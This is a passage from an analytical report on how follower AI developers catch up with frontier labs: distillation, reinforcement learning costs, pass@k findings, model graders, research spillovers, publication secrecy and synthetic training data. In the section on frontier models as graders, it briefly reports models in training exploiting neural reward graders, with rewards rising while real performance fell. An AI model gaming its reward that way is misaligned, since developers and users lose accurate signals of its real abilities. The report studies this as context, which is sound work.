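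### Other ways to get a starting set

Even without a model like R1-Zero, a developer can do without a teacher by having its current model attempt each problem many times, fine-tuning the model on the correct solutions and repeating the process. The cost depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose the developer wants 1,000 correct solutions, each attempt takes 5,000 tokens, and the model costs $1 per million tokens to run.

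| Source of the solutions | Success rate | Attempts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model at $10 per million tokens | 50% | 2,000 | $100 |
| Developer's own model | 1% | 100,000 | $500 |
| Developer's own model | 0.01% | 10 million | $50,000 |

If the student succeeds 1% of the time, using a teacher saves $400, which is trivial for a company that trains large models. At 0.01%, the saving is large enough to matter to a small developer. If the student never succeeds, this method doesn't work. A teacher is therefore most valuable for tasks that the student almost never completes.

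People can also write the solutions. American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire engineers and other professionals to produce and judge training examples. One could say that they distil from human experts, while Chinese developers distil from American models because it is cheaper. Interconnected, a blog unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects, reports that China has no comparable industry, based on visits to most of the leading Chinese developers. One team had tried local suppliers and found the quality too poor. The blog predicts that Chinese companies will fill this gap if there is enough demand, since the business is easy to enter and needs no technical breakthrough. It says an end to distillation would be "a temporary setback for some labs".

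Interconnected also argues that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot need distillation more than developers inside large technology groups, which can train on data from their own users. This fit Anthropic's first three accusations well, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi too, and its largest count by far is for Alibaba. If those accusations are correct, some developers with a rich parent company and plenty of users still want Claude's outputs.

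### Small models do better with a teacher

The case for reinforcement learning is much weaker for small models. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on about 800,000 examples. Three quarters of the examples were reasoning traces from one of R1's intermediate versions. The Qwen students' AIME scores ranged from 28.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 72.6% for the 32-billion-parameter one. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored slightly lower than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, so size wasn't the only influence. None of the students had reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, although Guo and colleagues thought it could raise their scores substantially.

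They then tested whether a smaller model could do as well without a teacher by applying R1-Zero's method to the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base.

| Test | Reinforcement learning on the 32B base | Distillation from R1 into the 32B base |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500, easier mathematics | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, science at PhD level | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2% | 57.2% |

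The distilled model scored higher on every test, with the largest lead on the hardest mathematics. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so two or three training passes over them cost only roughly $5,000 on the usual assumptions. DeepSeek doesn't say how much the reinforcement learning run on the 32-billion-parameter model cost.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the computing time for a similar comparison, the one that Thinking Machines Lab cited. Reinforcement learning used about ten times as many chip-hours as on-policy distillation but produced a lower score. At $2 per chip-hour, it cost about $36,000, compared with $3,600 for distillation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the teacher's feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward per attempt. The comparison makes reinforcement learning look better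 than it would without a teacher, because both runs started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the answers of larger Qwen models.

Alibaba put only its two flagships, with 235 billion and 32 billion parameters, through the full training process and distilled them into six smaller models. The 32-billion-parameter flagship scored 81.4% on AIME 2024, well above DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The two scores aren't a fair test of the methods, because Alibaba's model had a newer base model and a starting set of examples. But they do suggest that a model of this size is large enough to benefit from reinforcement learning.

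In the R1 and Qwen3 experiments, each company distilled from its own model. A rival with one strong large model can do the expensive reinforcement learning once and then use that model to teach its small ones. The results are therefore evidence against training every small model by reinforcement learning, but not against Lambert's claim that Chinese developers could manage without Claude. A developer that can't afford to train any large model needs a teacher from somewhere else.

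### OpenAI's answers in DeepSeek's data

R1-Zero had no teacher during reinforcement learning, but its base model, V3-Base, may have learned from one earlier. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have indirectly learned from them. They say DeepSeek didn't intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pre-training, when developers often use their best text.

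This is DeepSeek's own account, and outsiders can't check it without the training data. It also doesn't address OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek extracted hidden reasoning traces, which would have been useful mainly for fine-tuning. But the web pages could have contributed only so much, because V3-Base's training text ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The text can't have included that model's answers, though it could have included some of the many shorter solutions that ordinary chatbots had written by then.

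Guo and colleagues add in the appendix that the pre-training text contained a substantial amount of mathematics and code, including much step-by-step reasoning. They say this enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could pick out and reinforce. If that is right, some of R1-Zero's ability came from its pre-training text, and an unknown part of that text came from OpenAI's models.

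### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning can only make better use of what a base model already does occasionally, a rival must get new abilities from another source. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the methods then in use had this limit. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary average score. With a large $k$, pass@k also counts problems that the model solves only rarely.

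Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 40%, but its average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

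A base model might guess the right number if it has enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a school mathematics set, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The results were the same in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes all the tests. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's solutions did better than its base at every number of attempts, which the researchers attribute to new ways of reasoning learned from the teacher. In the one comparison in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, on-policy distillation also raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not.

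If this holds generally, a rival's own reinforcement learning makes its model more reliable, but new abilities have to come from pre-training or a teacher. That would support the view that rivals catch up by training on frontier outputs. But reliability is much of what a rival is trying to match. Customers can't do much with a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts unless they have a program that picks out the right answer. A company can train such a model without a teacher until it usually succeeds at the first attempt, which creates most of the commercial value.

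The evidence about distillation is also narrow, since it concerns only one small student model. Its teacher, R1, was far larger and had been trained with reinforcement learning. The result shows that a small model can learn things from a large one that it couldn't discover alone, but not that a company with a large model needs someone else's as a teacher.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to existing methods and leave open whether more training would change it. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and one of their programming models had trained on only 12,000 problems. When they increased the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it.

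*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side. A curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of tasks, could help because under the GRPO equations a question that the model always fails produces no signal. Practice on easier versions may raise the model's success rate above zero, and reinforcement learning can then work on the original question. A teacher's worked solution has the same effect with less effort. The dispute is therefore partly about cost, since a curriculum would weaken the case for a teacher only if designing it cost less than buying the solutions.

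### Frontier models as graders

A rival's own reinforcement learning can still involve a teacher model. If Claude grades the attempts, as Anthropic says it did for DeepSeek and Z.ai, the student model learns partly from Claude even though Claude never writes a solution.

DeepSeek's published method did not need a frontier model as a teacher for mathematics, logic and programming competitions, because programs checked the answers. Guo and colleagues avoided using neural networks as graders for these tasks, since a model in training tends to find answers that score well without being correct. When they used a neural network to reward helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance in programming competitions fell. They therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 updates.

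Both companies report using their own models as graders where programs weren't enough. DeepSeek-V3 judged some of R1's fine-tuning data, and an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate test cases for thousands of competition problems. Alibaba used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from its previous generation, to compare Qwen3's answers with reference answers. Comparing an answer with a correct one is usually easier than solving the problem, so the grader can be weaker than the student. When there is no reference answer, as in writing or long software tasks, the quality of the grader matters more, and a frontier model could help a lot.

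Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used Claude to grade a live reinforcement learning run, because DeepSeek's access was spread over so many accounts. The volume of use in the period he was writing about also supports his doubt, since the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first reported would have graded less than 3% of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts. Anthropic's count for July 2026 is much larger, so it is again uncertain whether DeepSeek used Claude this way.

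A rival can also buy a limited number of judgements from Claude and train its own grader on them, instead of sending Claude every attempt. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness grader on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 had judged each pair four times, making at least 264,000 judgements. At four judgements per pair, even 150,000 exchanges would cover more than 37,000 pairs. A small purchase could thus influence a whole training run, and counts of exchanges would understate its value. Nobody has published a comparison of the same run graded by Claude and by a rival's own model, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

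### How far rivals' own research can take them

DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm is an example of rivals' own research. The older standard algorithm trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. GRPO drops that network and compares the attempts with one another, which saves memory and computing. Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen3, and most of the trained models that Yue and colleagues tested were also produced with it.

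Epoch AI accepts that a shortage of chips can push researchers towards efficient ideas like this one, but doubts that companies with less computing power find new methods faster than the leaders. The leaders have more chips for experiments and can pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But a rival that just wants to match last year's frontier only has to find or learn the methods eventually, and at a lower cost than the pioneer.

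Epoch AI estimates a larger benefit from distillation than Lambert's remarks suggest. It thinks, on weak evidence, that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the computing a rival needs several-fold. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit for that case. A saving of that size would still leave rivals with a lot of work, especially against competitors with ten times their computing power, but it would be far larger than the few per cent that a starting set was worth to DeepSeek. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek's covers reasoning traces for a model that had already finished pre-training, while Olmo 3's also reflects synthetic text from earlier stages, where a rival spends much more on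 computing.

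## The view that the debt is to published methods and proof that a thing can be done

The fourth view is that latecomers owe the leaders mainly for what economists call spillovers, where one company's research helps others that did not pay for it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without another company's worked solutions, but it already knew that a reasoning model was possible because OpenAI had released o1 about four months before R1 came out.

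OpenAI once benefited in the same way. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, credits the wide circulation of that paper with speeding up development of large language models, including OpenAI's GPT. At the time, Google had no chatbot whose answers OpenAI could have copied.

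### What a follower doesn't have to find out

Companies rarely publish their failures, but researchers who change employers know about them. This knowledge can save a follower a lot of money, and so can just knowing that an approach works.

Suppose a pioneering developer can think of ten ways to train a new kind of model, and at most one of them works. Each test costs $20 million, and the final training run costs $30 million. The pioneer thinks there is a 30% chance that any of the ten works, and tests them one at a time until one succeeds or all have failed. Followers face the same costs but start with more knowledge than the pioneer had.

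| What the developer knows at the start | Average tests per success | Average cost per success | Final run's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the pioneer) | 28.8 | $607 million | 5% |
| One of the ten works | 5.5 | $140 million | 21% |
| One works, and three particular ones don't | 4 | $110 million | 27% |
| One of a particular three works | 2 | $70 million | 43% |
| Which one works, but not the details | 1 | $50 million | 60% |
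| The complete recipe | 0 | $30 million | 100% |

The pioneer's figure is high because it includes failed projects. With a 30% chance of success, there are on average 2.3 failures for every success, and each costs $200 million. The largest saving in the table, $467 million, therefore comes from knowing that one of the approaches works. This saving is smaller when the project looked likely to succeed beforehand. If the pioneer had been 90% sure, its average cost would have been $162 million, and proof of success would have saved a follower only $22 million. Proof is therefore worth most after a surprising breakthrough, while a detailed recipe is valuable even when everyone expected success.

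### Two imitations

Some reasoning models that other developers released within months of o1 took several times less compute to train than o1 did. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, but this is speculative and assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute after pre-training. At the chip prices assumed earlier, R1's training would cost about $9 million and o1's about $88 million.

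The tenfold difference doesn't measure what DeepSeek saved by knowing about o1, because most of the computing in both estimates went into the base models, and the training text for DeepSeek's base model ended two months before o1's release. DeepSeek had other ways to economise. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the final run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and attributes DeepSeek's strong performance to more efficient methods. Knowledge of o1 could have shortened only the search for a way to train the base model to reason, and DeepSeek hasn't published what that search cost.

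R1 is also a doubtful example of learning only from proof that a thing can be done, since OpenAI claims that DeepSeek extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If this is true, Anthropic was probably already close to having one. OpenAI had also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the gap between release dates is a poor guide to how long imitation takes.

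AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is a clearer case. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months with a system called RoseTTAFold, before DeepMind had released the model. According to Epoch AI, the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted structures directly from sets of related protein sequences. They also knew that it used attention, a mechanism by which a network weighs the parts of its input against one another, and a component designed to respect rotations in space. They didn't know the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details in July 2021, on the same day RoseTTAFold appeared.

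RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy from a protein-prediction competition, and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. RoseTTAFold's academic developers trained it for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch AI converts to 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, about half its estimate for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was nonetheless more efficient in its use of computing, because RoseTTAFold's score was so much lower. The academics were roughly in the position of the follower in the table who knows which approach works but not the details. That was enough to get within about ten points of AlphaFold 2 with roughly half the computing, and the remaining gap presumably depended partly on details that DeepMind had not disclosed.

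### Whether useful discoveries need frontier spending

Followers owe the leaders less if other people could have made the same discoveries cheaply. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines this by listing 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the hardware, where that information was available.

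The experiments in the original Transformer paper took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, which is about $90 of computing at the prices used here. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though testing them could require many chips at once. Researchers limited either to the amount of computing OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 or to eight H100 chips could have developed about half of the innovations.

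Barnett also lists 17 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3, 12 of which came from outside DeepSeek. The true share of outside ideas may be higher, since companies tend to cite their own work. This count is direct evidence that a successful follower relied heavily on published research, although much of that research did not need a frontier budget.

However, research is getting more expensive. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the number of operations has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $2.2 million at the same prices. Barnett notes that this is still 10 to 100 times less computing than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

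Barnett's figures leave out much of what the leaders pay for. They cover the experiments that researchers reported when an idea worked, but not the failed attempts before it or the later tests on much larger models. They also exclude methods that closed companies never published. In the example of the ten approaches, he would count the successful $20 million test but not the rest of the search. His estimates are therefore a good guide to what a well-informed researcher needs, but not to the cost of acquiring that knowledge.

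### Why the same idea saves a large developer more

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the most important benefits of better algorithms vary with scale, which makes it more important to test ideas at large scale. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tried to reproduce this gain by removing modern components from a small Transformer, one at a time and then together. Most components saved less than half the computing. All the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, made the small model 7.9 times more efficient in total. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

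They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. They express this advantage as a function $f(C)$. If the older method needs $C$ operations to reach a given loss, the newer one needs $C/f(C)$. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$ for an LSTM and to $C^{-\beta}$ for a Transformer. Then

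$$f(C) = k\,C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

where $k$ is a constant. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the Transformer saves the same proportion at every scale. If $\beta$ is larger, the saving grows. For example, if ten times more computing cuts the LSTM's removable loss by 15% and the Transformer's by 20%, $f$ rises 1.9-fold with each tenfold increase in $C$. A million times more computing then makes the advantage more than 40 times as large.

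In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one that takes more computing to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which is typical for a notable model in 2023, and obtain the following gains over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
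| Better division of computing between model size and training text | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes in the estimate | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as small as 20-fold. So a decade of research may have saved someone with a tiny model less than cheaper hardware did, even though it saved the largest developers thousands of dollars for every dollar they spent on training.

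These results support the fourth view in one respect. Google published the Transformer, and DeepMind researchers published the improved rule for dividing up the computing. A company that trains models on DeepSeek's scale could get the full benefit of both big changes without paying for the research, but it gets that benefit only once. The only newer design in the estimate, the mixture-of-experts model, saves a constant factor of about two compared with an ordinary Transformer.

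The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Researchers have also put far less work into tuning LSTMs for large scale than into tuning Transformers. The earlier 22,000-fold figure is 6.5 times the estimated total, and the researchers think the gap could come from better data or from many small changes they didn't test. Their study covers progress only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

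If an idea's value grows with scale, a small experiment may not reveal how good it is. Josephson cites multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major problem, and its benefits were not obvious. In his team's tests on a model with 165 million parameters, three techniques that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold efficiency gain. He puts the gain from techniques that need scale, chiefly the Transformer, at 10- to 50-fold or more.

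The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can now afford runs near the frontier. Josephson accepts this as a fair point but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. Few independent researchers have that many, though the larger Chinese developers do. The leaders' big runs are therefore most useful to followers as evidence that a method still works at scales they couldn't easily test. A follower that knows or can guess the leader's method can infer this from the finished model's success.

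### What followers still spend on experiments

Epoch AI's main evidence against a large role for spillovers is that Z.ai and MiniMax use only a small share of their research computing for final training runs. Denain and Wu's totals allow a closer comparison.

| Company and period | Research computing | Final runs | Everything else | Everything else per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5,000 million | $480 million | $4,520 million | $9.40 |
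| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | $189 million | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | $109 million | $3.40 |

In the ten-approach example, a developer that spent 12% or 23% of its budget on the final run would have known little more than that one of the approaches worked. But real budgets cover much besides the search for a known result, and both Chinese companies also do original research. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the spending overstates how much experimental computing the companies did.

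The absolute amounts fit the fourth view better than the shares do. Z.ai spent about one twenty-fourth as much as OpenAI on everything except final runs. But Z.ai's models were weaker, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's discoveries saved it money. Showing that would require comparing two companies that built equally good models, one before the method became known and one after.

Epoch AI has other reasons to doubt that spillovers could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. One study of ordinary companies found that when firms with similar technology increased their research spending by 10%, a company's own market value rose by 2 to 3%. Epoch AI admits that this isn't directly comparable, but the finding doesn't suggest an effect large enough to close a tenfold gap. And even a follower that completely understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps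 three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving its models during that time.

These are good arguments that copying methods won't put a poorer company in the lead, but they are weaker as arguments about the cost of matching an older model. A three-month delay hardly matters to a company trying to reach last year's level. The leader's use of the same method doesn't affect that company's costs either, although it matters a great deal in a race.

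### Methods that flow the other way

Leaders learn from followers too. DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs by storing a compressed record of earlier text. A company with far more chips can use both methods. Researchers also move in both directions. Epoch AI mentions people who left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral, but many more have left universities with little computing power for companies with a lot.

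Followers also learn from one another. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* draws on conversations in early 2026 with people at AI companies in Beijing, who said that other Chinese developers often build on DeepSeek's open releases. One of them described a belief at their company that waiting for DeepSeek's next model could achieve more than months of experiments. They claimed that Moonshot had based Kimi K2.5's design on DeepSeek-V3, and that Z.ai had based GLM-5 on DeepSeek-V3.2.

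They also described a second-hand market in training data. A leading developer might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples that the supplier agrees not to resell for a month or two. After that, a Chinese company could allegedly buy part of the same set for $1 million to $2 million. The follower would benefit from data the leader had paid to collect, without using any answers from the leader's model.

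These claims are unverified and off the record. AI Proem warns that they understate the companies' own work, since Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on roughly 15 trillion additional tokens. But if DeepSeek does supply the methods that other Chinese developers use, some of their debt is to a company that chose to publish and had itself learned much from others.

### How much of the knowledge is shared

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate progress that all developers share from advantages that belong to particular companies. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. For each one, they related its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. They measured scores in log-odds, the logarithm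 of the ratio between right and wrong answers. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Release in the last of three periods instead of the first raised them by 0.69 at the same compute. Shared progress was therefore equivalent to increasing the compute by a factor of

$$10^{0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5$$

Mertens and colleagues also looked at the smallest models from major developers that scored above a low threshold on the test. The compute needed to reach that threshold fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company-specific techniques contributing about equally. This counts against the claim that followers owe most of their savings to public methods. The researchers conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

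But neither half of the saving corresponds neatly to one of the four views. The company-specific half can include the use of teacher models, which the researchers list among its possible causes. It probably does here, because the small model at the end of the comparison is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down one of its own larger models and distilling the original into what remained. The shared half covers anything that improved for everyone over time, which includes published methods but would also include a general habit of training on ChatGPT's answers. Many of the compute figures for the largest closed models are also outside estimates, although the main pattern holds without them.

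### What the leaders still publish

When OpenAI began in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code. But from GPT-3 onwards, it kept its models' parameters and training procedures secret, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. Much of the industry did the same. Albergotti reported in early 2024 that leading companies were asking staff to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

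Google DeepMind became more restrictive about publishing in 2025, requiring several approvals and holding back certain papers for six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* describes a similar move away from open research at Meta and OpenAI. A six-month embargo hurts a rival at the frontier, but a company trying to match a year-old model can still read the paper in time.

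Companies have also become less open about individual models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall comes from changes to the index, which tightened its criteria and added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the average would be about 49. But Google, OpenAI and xAI were among six companies that scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that their developers no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time.

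These scores are an imperfect measure of how well methods spread. DeepSeek got only 32 points, although it has published its training algorithms in enough detail for others to use them. The index also covers copyright, customer use and social impact, none of which would help a rival train a model.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted empirical papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share with at least one industry author had fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. The remaining industry papers document their methods better. One possible explanation is that companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. If so, followers still get good descriptions of older methods but fewer of the newest ones.

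In October 2026, РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности* relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted control over what outside safety evaluators publish, partly because they feared that technical secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI usually removes confidential information. Both companies evidently think that a rival could gain from a description of their methods, even without their models' answers.

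## Whether the teacher has to be a frontier model

Developers can use many models as teachers, including open-weight ones that are free to download. If those teach nearly as well as the newest Claude or GPT, the leading companies have little control over how cheaply others catch up. Much of the evidence comes from synthetic training text, because researchers can have models of different strengths write the same kind of text, train identical students on each version and compare the results.

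### Textbooks written by models

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft tested how small a language model could be and still write coherent English. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a dataset of short stories, *TinyStories*, in words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-2's size, learned from this dataset to write similar stories that were fluent and several paragraphs long, but they could write about little else.

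Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), also at Microsoft, applied the idea to programming in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. Their model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and trained for four days on eight chips. GPT-3.5 generated about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises for it. The researchers used GPT-4, the frontier model, only to grade a sample of files, then trained a small classifier on those grades to select another 6 billion tokens from the web. phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, on the first attempt. OpenAI had reported 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4. phi-1 thus did slightly better than GPT-3.5, which had generated its textbooks and was already a generation behind the frontier.

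Microsoft's phi-4, from December 2024, relied on a stronger teacher. Its main teacher was GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, 40% of them synthetic. Its developers had only about 400 billion tokens of distinct synthetic text, so the model trained on most of it several times. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) compares phi-4 with GPT-4o.

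| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, science at PhD level | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 80.4% | 74.6% |
| HumanEval, programming | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 3.0% | 39.4% |

A student can beat its teacher at mathematics because its developer can filter what the teacher writes. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. If it tries eleven times, most of its answers will be correct about 75% of the time, so a student trained on the majority answers learns from better work than the teacher usually produces. Microsoft used such votes, ran generated code against tests, and based many exercises on passages written by people. These methods don't help much with isolated facts, which a small network has less room to store. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) notes that phi-4's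 developers also acknowledged the weak factual grounding of synthetic text.

The scores for phi-1 and phi-4 can't show whether a weaker teacher would have done as well, because those comparisons don't hold the student fixed and change only the teacher. Researchers have since run such a comparison for a different kind of synthetic text.

### From writing new text to rewriting old text

Rewriting a web page should require a less capable teacher than writing a textbook, because the page already supplies the facts. The model changes how they are presented, for example by turning a rambling article into questions and answers. Developers now do this on a very large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of the Nemotron-CC dataset rephrased two trillion tokens.

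Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared the two methods by having a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral rewrite web pages and write new textbooks, then training hundreds of models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures. With large amounts of training text, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary pages reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on ordinary pages. Training only on rewritten pages brought no such gain, and training only on textbooks made the student notably worse. For small students with little training text, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

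The model that wrote these textbooks was much weaker than the ones Microsoft used, which might explain why the textbooks helped so little. But Kang and colleagues measured loss on a wide range of English text, whereas Microsoft reported scores on exams and exercises, where textbooks have an advantage.

*BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple rewriting task, summarising web pages, could replace much textbook writing. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries, and a student model trained on them scored about 47% on a group of 14 tests. A student trained on Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style documents written by a larger Mistral model, also scored about 47%, while one trained on ordinary web text scored 45.5%. Part of the benefit of synthetic textbooks may therefore simply be a higher density of information, which a modest model can produce from someone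 else's text.

Rewriting can save computation even after counting what the teacher uses. Maini and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter student trained on 23.2 billion tokens of their mixture performed as well as one trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that cuts training from 8.6 × 10²¹ operations to 1.1 × 10²¹. If a rewriter of the same size produced half the mixture, reading and writing equal amounts, it would add about 0.4 × 10²¹ operations, leaving a nearly sixfold saving. The advantage over the best rival synthetic dataset was smaller, with the student needing 2.7 times fewer tokens.

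### Does a larger rewriter help?

Three groups tested this by giving the same rewriting instructions to models of different sizes.

| Study | Student's parameters | Rewriter's parameters | Student's result with each rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 1 billion | 3, 8 and 70 billion | 8 billion beat 3 billion; 70 billion was no better than 8 billion, and worse for one style |
| Maini and colleagues | 1 billion | 1, 3 and 8 billion | 47.3%, 48.8%, 49.2% |
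| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 0.27, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | 13.8, 15.3, 15.1, 14.7, 14.8 |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 6.2 billion | 0.27, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | 14.4, 16.9, 16.7, 17.1, 16.7 |

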